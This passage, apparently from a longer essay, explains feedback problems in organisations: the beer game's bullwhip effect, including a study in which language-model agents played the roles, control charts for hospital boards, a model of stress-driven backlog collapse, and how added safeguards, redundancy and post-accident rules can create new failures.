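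Two of the factories show how much this matters. In the Grizzly team, the factory player ignored outstanding orders. For three straight weeks he ordered about two-thirds of his shortage, before any of those orders arrived. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and his stock later rose to 69 cases. His gain of 0.65 was above the 0.62 limit for readings two steps old, so the simple model also predicts growing swings. The factory player in the Suds team received even larger orders from his distributor, but he counted everything on order and used a gain of 0.35. His orders swung less than those he received.

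The best settings in Sterman's simulations were α = 1 and β = 1, which mean correcting fully every week and counting all the beer on order. A full correction is safe here because players track the sum of stock and outstanding orders, which changes as soon as they place an order, even though the beer arrives later.

After the game, players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, with peaks of 12 to 40 cases, and blamed the customers for their losses. Few suspected their own decisions. Many said they needed better forecasts, but a player who ignores outstanding orders would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

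Sterman suggested that the problem lies more in whole markets than in individual managers forgetting what they have on order, which a real company's records would usually show. Each property developer, for example, knows about its own unfinished offices but not its competitors', so together they can build too many. He left this hypothesis for others to test.

### Later tests with people and language models

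The players' confusion about demand could explain some of the swings. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this confusion by telling every player how demand would vary, and they also removed the usual operational causes. The bullwhip effect still occurred, which supports Sterman's view that it comes from how people order.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave the four roles to several AI language models and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models incurred roughly twice the costs of the student teams, but two newer ones, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B, had costs 33 and 77 per cent lower than the students'.

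Costs varied widely between runs, even when the average was good. GPT-5 mini's average cost over 30 identical games was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers ordered four cases every week. Orders within the chain still varied from run to run, and the variation grew towards the factory and over the course of the game. Nothing outside the chain had changed, so the models were reacting to a disturbance they had created themselves.

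Asking Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not make its orders steadier, which suggests a consistent mistake rather than random ones. Long and colleagues mention overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already ordered but not yet delivered, much as Sterman's players did. Capping each order with a budget cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games, with rewards for lower costs, reduced its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353.

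These results come from a preprint and from fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would behave. But they show that the bullwhip effect can occur without human impatience or panic. More information does not reliably prevent the effect either. When *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated one of Croson and Donohue's experiments with language models, the LLaMA and Qwen models mostly failed to use shared stock figures to steady their orders.

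### Monthly figures and control charts

Managers who review monthly figures face the same problem as the funnel's operator. A February 2015 report by the Capital Region of Denmark, which runs six hospitals and 11 mental health centres, gave monthly counts of one type of unwanted incident in mental healthcare. The target was at most ten a month. The report coloured the three months above the target red and the others green. Yet the months differed from one another no more than they would by chance, so the red months needed no separate explanation. Two people who worked on quality in the region wrote that managers often acted on red results and left green ones alone, or even celebrated them.

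Suppose incidents happen independently and average eight a month. By chance alone, about 18 per cent of months will have more than ten, so a manager who flags those months as red will see roughly two a year even if nothing changes. If he orders new procedures after a month with 13 incidents, the next month will have fewer 94 per cent of the time, even if the procedures do nothing. He will probably conclude that they worked and respond to the next red month in the same way. Staff then have to keep changing how they work, which can add more variation.

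Boards can make the same mistake. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, a quality manager described senior managers and a board becoming alarmed by a red flag when the hospital was doing fine. The study also found that board members could get used to red flags if targets were so ambitious that the flags appeared all the time.

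The control chart, invented by the American engineer Walter Shewhart in 1924, helps separate noise from change. It plots results over time around their average, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below. In the example with eight incidents a month, the standard deviation is the square root of eight, or about 2.8, which puts the upper limit at 16.5. The lower limit would be negative, so it isn't useful here. A month with 13 incidents is well within the limits and needs no special action. If eight a month is too many, managers need to change the whole process instead of looking for what went wrong in one month.

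A point outside the limits on a control chart probably has a specific cause. On a chart of weekly waiting times at a large Danish university hospital, one week in early August, during the summer holidays, fell below the lower limit. When the holiday period was given separate limits, every week fell within the limits for its period, which suggested that the hospital had two different problems to solve.

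Setting the limits involves the same trade-off as setting an alarm threshold. If results follow a bell curve, about three in a thousand will fall outside limits of three standard deviations by chance. The Danish region's top managers tracked about 25 measures, so they could expect roughly one false signal a year from monthly charts. With limits of two standard deviations, they could expect about 14. However, wide limits detect small changes slowly. If the true average moved by one standard deviation, a point would take 44 months on average to cross a limit of three standard deviations. Users therefore also look for patterns inside the limits, such as eight results in a row on the same side of the average.

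Boards need to know which limits a control chart uses, but *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) found this information on only six of 72 charts in English hospital board papers.

Following a control chart means setting the gain to zero, or leaving the funnel where it is, while results stay inside the limits. This is right for a stable process. When conditions drift constantly, as in Macgregor's chemical plants, small regular corrections usually do better than waiting for a signal.

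The best evidence that control charts help patients comes from two randomised trials summarised by Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*. Hospitals that used the charts had fewer infections in one trial and fewer adverse events in surgery in the other. An outside organisation prepared the charts in both trials, so hospitals that make their own may get different results.

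Persuading boards to use control charts was difficult at first. According to Riley (2021), when a national training programme began in 2017, most boards in England's National Health Service believed that red, amber and green ratings gave them a strong basis for oversight. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues then tested the training in 15 hospitals that had been slow to adopt control charts. Control charts' share of all charts in board papers rose by 29 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 30 points in the others, perhaps because the national campaign reached both groups. The trial counted the charts that boards received but did not measure whether boards stopped reacting to noise.

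## How a backlog of small problems leads to sudden collapse

Correcting problems takes time, so if they arrive faster than people can resolve them, a backlog builds up. The pressure may also slow people down, which makes the backlog grow faster. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modelled this process mathematically to explain how events that are easy to handle one at a time can together cause a disaster.

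### The model

In the model, an interruption is an unexpected outside event that stops someone from completing a task or plan, such as a garbled radio message while a crew prepares for take-off. Rudolph and Repenning considered only interruptions that people know how to handle and must handle to survive. They measured each interruption by the number of mental steps needed to resolve it. An extra aircraft on approach might take an experienced controller a few steps, while one with a serious mechanical fault would take many.

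Unresolved interruptions stay in a backlog, P. If A interruptions arrive each minute and people correctly resolve R, then

change in P per minute = A − R.

People want to clear the backlog within a certain time T, which was one minute in the example of an airline crew. They therefore need to resolve P/T interruptions a minute. Stress, S, is this needed rate divided by the normal rate, which Rudolph and Repenning set at 10 a minute:

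S = (P/T)/10.

The actual rate then depends on stress:

R = 10 × f(S),

where f first rises and then falls. Some pressure makes people work faster, but under too much they lose track of what is outstanding, fail to recall what they know and make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment in which mice received electric shocks of different strengths as they ran through a maze.

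The shape of f determines whether the loop balances or amplifies. A larger backlog raises stress, which is a positive link, and resolving interruptions shrinks the backlog, which is a negative link. While stress makes people faster, the loop has only that one negative link, so it balances. Once stress makes people slower, the loop has two negative links, so it amplifies.

### The stable backlog and the tipping point

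To illustrate these equations with a made-up curve, suppose f(S) = S(3 − S)/2, T is one minute and 10 interruptions arrive every minute. The team then resolves P(30 − P)/20 interruptions a minute.

| Backlog | Stress | Resolved per minute | Change in backlog per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | +3.75 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 11.25 | −1.25 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 10.45 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 0 |
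| 21 | 2.1 | 9.45 | +0.55 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | +3.75 |

The backlog stays constant at 10 and at 20, because the team resolves as many interruptions as arrive. The equilibrium at 10 is stable, because the backlog returns to 10 after a small disturbance. The equilibrium at 20 is unstable. If the backlog falls by one interruption, it shrinks back towards 10, but if it rises by one, it grows without limit. Rudolph and Repenning compare this threshold to the number of infected people at which an outbreak becomes an epidemic. Both are *tipping points*, beyond which a system moves away from its normal state instead of returning to it.

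The team works fastest with a backlog of 15, well before the tipping point. Between 15 and 20 it slows down but still resolves problems faster than they arrive, so it can recover. Near the tipping point, collapse is much faster than recovery. A backlog of 19 takes almost nine minutes to fall to 11, while one of 21 takes less than three and a half minutes to reach 30, at which the team resolves nothing.

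### Surges and random variation

Rudolph and Repenning first simulated a one-minute surge in interruptions. When arrivals doubled, the backlog grew, people worked faster and the system returned to normal. When arrivals rose by 120 per cent, the system collapsed. At about the seventh minute, the team began resolving fewer interruptions than were arriving, and the backlog grew rapidly even though arrivals had long since returned to normal. The made-up curve gives the same result. Doubling arrivals for a minute raises the backlog to about 19, and a 120 per cent surge raises it to about 21.

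An investigator who looked only at the workload in the final minutes would find nothing unusual, because the surge that caused the collapse would already be over. A surge almost as large might have done no harm on another day.

Real interruptions arrive unevenly, so Rudolph and Repenning next let the arrival rate vary at random around an average of 10 a minute. With a standard deviation of 1, the system coped. With a standard deviation of 2, it ran normally for more than 50 minutes, then passed the tipping point and collapsed within a few minutes.

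Those results came from single runs, so they repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each of 12 standard deviations, from 10 to 50 per cent of the average. The average time to collapse fell steeply as variation increased. Even at the lowest setting, equal to the standard deviation of 1 in the run that coped, the system lasted anywhere from 78 minutes to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). A long period without a crisis is therefore weak evidence of safety, as it was with the space shuttle's earlier safe flights.

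### Tenerife and the USS Vincennes

The model began with Karl Weick's analysis of a collision between KLM and Pan Am Boeing 747s in Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. Both aircraft had diverted there because a bomb had closed Las Palmas airport. As Rudolph and Repenning retell it, the KLM crew were close to the legal limit on their working hours, the runways were narrow for 747s, cloud was drifting across the airfield and the control tower's messages were garbled. A trained crew could have handled any one of these problems. As the problems accumulated, the crew communicated less clearly and noticed less, until the captain began his take-off without clearance. The cloud hid the Pan Am aircraft, which had missed its turning and was still on the runway.

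Rudolph and Repenning's other main case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting gunboats when an unidentified aircraft approached, and its crew had seven minutes to decide what to do. One of the ship's guns had jammed. Crew members sometimes heard different messages in their left and right ears, and everyone had to stop listening when they changed radio channels. They suggest that these demands had probably brought the crew close to the tipping point, so one more demand could have impaired the crew's judgement enough to make them mistake an airliner for a fighter.

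The model fits both accounts, but neither is a test of it. Rudolph and Repenning built it partly from the Tenerife case, so it was bound to fit that one. Nobody counted how many interruptions either crew had outstanding, or how quickly they dealt with them. Earlier analyses of the *Vincennes* emphasised biased reasoning, ambiguous information, the captain's personality and the design of the displays, any of which could have caused the error without a backlog.

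### Monitoring as extra work

Someone has to read each alert, answer each request for a report and attend each review. If the same people are also handling the emergency, monitoring adds to the interruptions it was meant to help them resolve. In the made-up example, the effect depends on how busy the team already is.

| Arrivals per minute | Normal backlog | Tipping point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
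| 8 | 7 | 23 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 11 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| 11.25 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A new alert that adds one interruption a minute to the usual 10 cuts the gap by more than half. The team would seem to be coping, and would even resolve more interruptions than before, but a much smaller surge could now make it collapse. If new alerts push arrivals above 11.25 a minute, which an alarm flood can do within seconds, the team can never keep up. But an alert that catches one fault before it causes five others reduces the team's work, so the alert's net effect on arrivals is what matters.

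Stopping to think also adds to the backlog. While the team in the example discusses what to do, it resolves nothing and 10 more interruptions arrive every minute. With a backlog of 10, it can stop for just under a minute before reaching the tipping point. With a backlog of 15 it has 30 seconds, and with 19 it has six seconds. An adviser who tells a struggling team to step back and question its assumptions may therefore cause the collapse.

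### Crises of quantity and crises of novelty

Advice to step back suits what Rudolph and Repenning call a novelty-induced crisis, in which none of people's usual responses work and they need time to find a new one. In a quantity-induced crisis, people know how to solve each problem but have too many at once. The centralised control and familiar routines of threat rigidity can then be useful because they speed up the work.

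Rudolph and Repenning therefore argue for fixed rules that people follow without question when they are close to their limit. Climbing teams on Everest, for example, often set a time when everyone must turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit. Lack of oxygen impairs climbers' judgement, so they are least able to decide well when the decision matters most. Rudolph and Repenning cite a disaster in which nine people, including two experienced guides, died after climbers broke such rules. A team can reconsider its turnaround time at base camp or after the expedition, when a mistake in the discussion would do little harm.

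A team can also drop some of its work. One night, an American aircraft carrier had five aircraft waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble, and others waiting to take off. Officers eventually sent the aircraft with the worst problems to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel on the way, and its crew ejected safely. Weick and his colleague Karlene Roberts had described the incident as a breakdown in coordination. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that sending the aircraft away, although it cost at least $38 million, may have kept the carrier's crew from passing the tipping point. The other aircraft landed safely, but nobody can know whether they would have if it had stayed.

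Many emergencies involve both novelty and quantity, and people facing one may not know which is the greater danger. A fixed rule that saves time in a crisis of quantity could keep them using the wrong response in a crisis of novelty. In simulated medical emergencies studied by Rudolph, trainee doctors often skipped the usual step of listing possible diagnoses. Her preliminary observations suggested that saying four or five symptoms and hypotheses aloud, and asking colleagues for input, often led them to a better solution in less than two minutes. Because this routine included questioning their first idea, they did not have to decide under pressure whether to do so.

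### A possible warning sign

Before a collapse in the model, output first rises as the backlog grows, then falls while the backlog keeps growing. Rudolph and Repenning propose using this pattern as an early warning if it holds up in real organisations.

A manager would have to track the backlog as well as the output. In the made-up example, the team resolves 10.8 interruptions a minute with a backlog of either 12 or 18, but it is comfortable at 12 and close to collapse at 18. Praising high output could also encourage people to take on more. As Rudolph and Repenning point out, extra effort works every time until the tipping point, so people learn from experience to trust it.

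The warning may come too late, however. During the 120 per cent surge in the example, output starts to fall at a backlog of 15, and the backlog reaches 20 about 27 seconds later. The warning would be more useful in work where a backlog builds over days, but it might not apply there, since the evidence for the stress curve comes mainly from tasks that last minutes or hours.

### Doubts about the assumptions

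Critics of the Yerkes–Dodson law have questioned whether researchers can reproduce it outside the original experiments. They also object that psychologists have applied it to anxiety, motivation, reward and much else, which makes "stress" too vague to test. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies that fail to support the law often look at long-term sources of strain, such as an unclear job description, whereas studies of urgent tasks tend to support it. They also cite many experiments in which people gave more correct responses as information arrived faster, but fewer once the rate passed a limit.

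There is a tipping point if unresolved work stays in the backlog and a large enough backlog slows people down. The exact shape of the curve relating backlog to working speed matters less than this eventual slowdown. People can sometimes drop work safely, in which case the backlog may stop growing before it does any harm.

Another assumption is that people notice their errors at once, so a badly handled interruption stays in the backlog, but errors often surface later. *When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) models services in which faster work relieves congestion now but can make it worse later by creating more rework. Under those conditions, output could look healthy while the real backlog was growing, and the proposed warning sign would appear late.

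Interruptions are hard to measure. AHRQ PSNet's *Caution, Interrupted* reports that emergency physicians are interrupted nearly once every five minutes on average, and that two-thirds of interruptions make them change task. This rate can't be compared with the model's 10 a minute, which refers to mental steps rather than events an observer can count. Without a way to convert between the two, nobody can calculate how close a real team is to its tipping point.

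### Evidence from hospitals under load

In *Learning from Accident and Error*, Morrison and Rudolph (2011) applied the model to emergency departments, but they too drew on case studies of disasters. Better evidence comes from studies of hospital records, though most of them tested only parts of the process.

Staff do speed up when they are busier. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* found that a 10 per cent increase in load shortened heart and chest surgery patients' stays by two days. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* used two years of records from 203 Californian hospitals and found that high occupancy led to earlier discharges until 93 per cent of beds were full, but beyond that stays grew longer again. The data suggested that this happened because the hospitals had already sent their healthier patients home and those who remained needed more care, although the pattern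 resembles the falling part of the stress curve.

In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied deaths among 82,280 patients with six high-risk conditions in 83 German hospitals. They argued that a hospital absorbs extra patients by using spare beds, calling in temporary staff, cancelling planned operations and relying on nurses and doctors to work harder. When these reserves run out, staff cut corners and make more errors. Deaths in the first week did not rise noticeably with occupancy until about 92.5 per cent of a department's beds were full (95 per cent confidence interval 88.9 to 96.0), and then rose sharply. Kuntz and colleagues attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths to occupancy above this level, or one in seven of the deaths among patients who experienced it.

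Kuntz and colleagues call 92.5 per cent occupancy a tipping point, but it differs from the one in Rudolph and Repenning's model. Each extra patient adds more harm above 92.5 per cent, but the results don't show that occupancy or errors then grow by themselves. A department could reach 95 per cent and return to 90 the following week. The study does support the idea that variation in occupancy matters as well as the average. They estimated that nearby hospitals could have avoided about a third of the deaths due to high occupancy by pooling their beds, which evens out local surges without adding capacity.

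English data show a less abrupt, broadly gradual rise in deaths at higher occupancy. In *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022) found that occupancy five percentage points higher was associated with 1.1 per cent more deaths overall and 3.1 per cent more after surgery. They found no clear link with emergency readmissions or, in their main analysis, with deaths from heart attacks, strokes or hip fractures. The link with overall deaths came from differences between hospitals, not from changes within one hospital over time, so poor management could explain both the crowding and the deaths. Their yearly figures would also hide a dangerous week; Kuntz and colleagues had daily figures for each department.

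The evidence that workload itself causes the harm is mixed. *Forecasting Mortality Associated Emergency Department Crowding with LightGBM and Time Series Data* lists studies from eight countries that link crowded emergency departments to higher mortality. Wretborn, Wilhelms and Ekelund (2023), in *Emergency department crowding and mortality*, note that in Sweden, occupancy had been linked to mortality, but earlier crowding measures based on staff workload had not. In a study of prescribing by emergency doctors, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, multitasking nearly doubled the rate of errors, but workload had no effect. The extra errors were procedural, such as missing drug units, rather than clinical. A research review, *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, found that interruptions were linked to higher workload and delayed tasks,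 but only one study linked them to more errors.

Delays can also create work without anyone becoming stressed. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) cites evidence that patients who wait longer to move from acute care to rehabilitation then need to stay there longer, which can prolong congestion. However, Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov found in *Service systems with slowdowns* that a queue can still perform well when its service rate falls only slightly as load increases.

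The closest real match to the simulated collapse comes from computer systems. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by employees of a large cloud computing company, describes rare failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. For example, when a server responds too slowly, other programs may resend their requests. The repeated requests add to the server's load and stop it from clearing its backlog, which leads to more repeats. This kind of collapse does not depend on the disputed psychology of stress, since it occurs in machines. To find out whether human teams collapse in the same way, researchers would need to record a team's backlog and its rate of correct work minute by minute, for example in simulated emergencies. They would also need to see whether the team recovers once the extra work stops.

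## How added safeguards create new ways to fail

A new alert adds work for the people who answer it. A backup pump, an extra guard or another signature is one more thing that can go wrong, and it may affect the parts around it in ways nobody planned. Organisations often add safeguards after an accident, which can create an amplifying loop in which accidents lead to more safeguards, the safeguards make the system more complicated, and the complications cause new accidents. Safeguards also prevent accidents, so a balancing loop operates at the same time.

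### Complexity and coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the Three Mile Island accident and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal", even though they may be rare, because they follow from the system's design.

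Perrow classified systems by two properties. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, defines one of them, *interactive complexity*, as the extent to which parts affect one another in unexpected ways that are hard to see or understand. When a machine on an assembly line breaks, the next station runs out of work and everyone can see why. In a nuclear plant, one failed component can disturb several other systems, and the operators have to work out the cause from the symptoms.

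*Tight coupling* means that one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack to stop it. In such a system, processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order and there is one main way to reach the goal. A university is complex but loosely coupled. A mistake in its timetable may have surprising effects, but staff usually have days to correct it.

Either property alone is easier to manage. People can investigate a surprising failure if it spreads slowly, and they can prepare for a fast one if they know what it will look like. In a system with both, failures can combine in ways nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them.

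Safety devices can increase both properties. A backup pump needs valves, controls and a power supply, and each may interact with the main system. An automatic shutdown can act faster than the operators can follow, leaving them less time to notice that it has responded to a false reading.

### The plate that blocked Fermi 1

Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, used liquid sodium coolant that entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the fuel. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design, someone realised that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers therefore added a cone-shaped structure to spread the fuel out, and covered its six sloping faces with zirconium plates about a millimetre thick to protect it from the heat.

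At least one plate came loose. The sodium carried it up against the underside of the core, where it blocked the flow to some of the fuel. In June 1966, instruments showed that the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than at others. In August the difference reached 40 to 47 per cent. Staff shut the reactor down and moved four assemblies to find out whether the fuel or the temperature sensors were at fault. They restarted it on 4 October.

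The next afternoon, with the reactor at about 15 per cent of full power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi* page, the accident caused no abnormal release outside the plant, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

A part added to limit the damage from a meltdown had therefore caused one, though some details are less certain than later accounts suggest. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, and Touran (2022) both report that the plate blocked 97 per cent of the coolant. According to Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, engineers had calculated that melting required blockages of 95 and 96 per cent in the two assemblies. In tests, the recovered plate blocked at most 92 per cent of the flow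 through one hole and 30 per cent through the next, and only a flattened model of it reached 97 per cent in both. Costello still considered the plate the probable cause, since its shape may have changed after the accident. Lochbaum also writes that two plates came loose. When Costello reported, the engineers had found only one, but two of the six positions were still out of view.

Fermi 1 fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, because a plate intended for use after a meltdown interfered with normal cooling. It fits tight coupling less well, because staff had warnings for almost four months. Lochbaum argues that they could have investigated properly in the summer, and adds that a sodium-cooled reactor in California had shown similar signs before it partly melted seven years earlier. The designers could also have asked what would happen if a plate broke off. If staff and designers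 did have these chances, the accident was avoidable, at least in this form.

Costello reports that engineers who inspected the vessel for loose parts found small aluminium shavings, which had probably come from their own viewing and lighting tubes scraping against the openings. Several metal springs were also bent, apparently by someone inserting the support for an inspection mirror. Costello judged the remaining shavings harmless.

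The owners then decided not to replace the missing plates, since later analysis showed that the complete loss of coolant flow the plates were designed for could not occur. They also added equipment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists guards to keep the fuel inlets clear, a new neutron monitor and an analyser to detect malfunctions. Touran notes that most later designs put holes in the sides of the inlets so that a loose object could not easily block them. This reduces the danger without adding another device for operators to watch.

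### Why a third backup may hardly help

Engineers call a system *redundant* when several of its components can do the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, a form of redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways this could backfire. A single cause might defeat several guards, guards might rely on one another to do the work, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected.

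Suppose a reactor has two channels that can each shut it down, and each fails with probability p = 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a flood, a faulty batch of parts or a bad maintenance instruction could disable both. If a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel, the probability that n channels all fail is approximately

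βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that all the channels fail separately. The table compares independent channels with channels where β is 0.1.

| Channels | Probability that all fail if independent | Probability that all fail if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

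When channels share causes of failure, adding a second one still cuts the risk by about nine-tenths. A third cuts the remaining risk by only 7 per cent, and adding more can never bring it below 0.001. Halving the share of failures with common causes helps much more than adding a third channel, reducing the risk with two channels to about 0.0006. Engineers can reduce that share by giving the channels different designs, separate power supplies and different maintenance crews.

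The two O-rings in a *Challenger* joint could fail together, because the same cold stiffened both and gas that got past the first could attack the second. NASA's four levels of flight review are a more extreme case because they all relied on the same engineering analysis. In the formula, β would be close to one, so four reviews would give little more protection than a single review.

In this formula, an extra channel is at worst useless, but an extra guard can do harm if he is working for the attackers. Suppose each guard fails to notice an intruder one time in ten, and has a one in 1,000 chance of being an accomplice who can defeat the whole force. The chance that an attack succeeds falls from about 10 per cent with one guard to 0.40 per cent with three, but then rises to 0.50 per cent with five. Extra machines can cause similar harm if each one can start a fire or trigger an unnecessary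 shutdown.

### Relying on the other person

Two people checking the same work may each assume the other will notice a mistake. Sagan calls this social shirking, though it does not require laziness. A busy inspector may sensibly spend less time on an item that a colleague will also check.

Suppose one inspector finds 90 per cent of faults. If a second inspector is equally careful and works independently, together they find 99 per cent. But if each relies on the other and finds only 65 per cent, together they find about 88 per cent, which is worse than one careful inspector. To match one careful inspector, each must find about 68 per cent. A second inspector is therefore worth having unless both people become much less careful.

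Sagan's third effect, overcompensation, is that people take more risk once they have a backup. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that NASA's decision-makers expected *Challenger* to survive a cold launch even if the primary O-ring failed. Confidence in the second ring made the launch seem safer to them than it was.

Taking more risk is sometimes reasonable. A factory with better fire protection may store more fuel to raise output, if it needs the fuel and understands how well the protection works. But managers may overestimate a safeguard and take too much risk. If the safeguard halves the risk of an accident but encourages them to operate in conditions that triple it, the overall risk rises to one and a half times its original level.

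In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as managers added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three effects, including failures from shared causes. A simulation cannot show how common these effects are among real guard forces.

In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn adds other ways a larger force might do harm. For example, guards may lose the sense that they are valued members of a team. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that the effects he described were occurring at American nuclear plants after the government ordered tighter security in response to the attacks. But he stresses, as Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments only show that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still make a plant much safer.

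### New rules after an accident

Adding a rule costs an organisation less than adding a pump or a guard. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Dekker (2003) recounts in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that headquarters in Europe soon sent out new rules, in documents several inches thick, to guarantee that nothing like it would happen again. He calls this a common reaction that does not necessarily prevent the next accident.

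People write such rules for the worst case. On most days there is more time and less danger than the rules assume, so those who follow them find quicker ways to work. Scott Snook, who studied the shootdown, called this gradual change *practical drift*. He also argued that a system may be loosely coupled for months and then become tightly coupled in unusual circumstances. People then depend on each other to follow rules that they have all stopped following.

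Managers may not know that work has moved away from the rules. Dekker describes aircraft maintenance, where supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the procedure. The mechanic signs to show that he finished the job despite missing tools or a plane that had to leave again within half an hour. He may be proud of his skill at finding solutions, and his employer benefits from it. But after an accident, investigators tend to see the same workarounds as violations and tell everyone to follow the rules.

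The new rules can widen the gap. They add work to each job, which leads to more shortcuts, and the next accident reveals those shortcuts and prompts more rules. Each increase leads to another, so the loop is amplifying. It weakens if the organisation also provides more time and better tools, or removes the rules that nobody can follow.

Stricter enforcement may reduce shortcuts, but it also discourages people from adapting rules when they should. Managers who punish every departure will get fewer adaptations that make things worse, but more cases in which people stick to a rule that no longer fits. Dekker cites the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, which killed 13 firefighters. He writes that they had kept carrying their heavy tools, as the rules required.

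His main example is Swissair flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested a fast descent, while the captain wanted to work through the checklists first. The case illustrates the dilemma, but it is weak evidence that the checklists caused the deaths, because Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in March 2003 that the fire would have made a safe landing at Halifax impossible even if the crew had headed there as soon as they smelled smoke.

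Dekker acknowledges that standard procedures have helped make commercial aviation safer, and he cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer in which pilots' departures from basic procedure were a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that such studies cover only accidents and leave out the flights on which pilots broke the same rules and landed safely.

Dekker recommends that organisations find out why work differs from procedure and train people to judge when to adapt. One airline researcher, for example, proposed teaching pilots which tasks to drop when they are overloaded. Dekker concedes that nobody yet knew how best to teach such judgement in general.

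### Safety clutter

Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term *safety clutter* in a 2018 paper of that name. It refers to procedures, documents, roles and activities that an organisation maintains in the name of safety but that do not make the work itself safer. Clutter grows through duplication, such as two forms covering the same hazard. It also grows when managers apply a rule for one dangerous task to many harmless ones, or specify a task in more detail than it needs.

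Rae, Provan and colleagues point out that adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. An accident gives managers an obvious reason to add a form, but nothing similar prompts them to remove one. Anyone who removes a form may be blamed for the next accident, whereas nobody notices the time workers waste on a form that stays. This clutter also uses up attention, so a worker who signs ten pointless forms may read the eleventh no more carefully, even if it matters.

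Pointless checks are often hard to identify because a check that finds one serious error in ten years will seem useless for most of that time. Staff at the hospital with the heparin overdoses may have abandoned their checks for this reason. Workers can say which checks they find useless, but someone also has to ask what each check is supposed to prevent and whether anything else would prevent it.

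In "Limits to Bureaucratic Growth" (1998), Martin Schulz studied the history of an American university's written rules and found that the university created new ones more slowly as the total grew. He explained that existing rules already covered many of the problems that might have prompted new ones. The total can still grow if the organisation rarely abolishes rules. A university has fewer accidents than a railway or a chemical plant, so it may add rules for different reasons.

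### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that handled dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, lists the original sites as the American air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime. The group later added Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

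Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the group's findings in a 1991 article. Staff at these sites knew their technology extremely well and worried about becoming complacent. Leaders treated safety and performance as equally important. On the carriers, at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, with an officer overseeing them. Even the most junior sailor could call off a landing.

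Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) later drew these practices together. They argued that reliable organisations look for small failures, resist simple explanations, watch closely how work is really going and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, these organisations let the people who know most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

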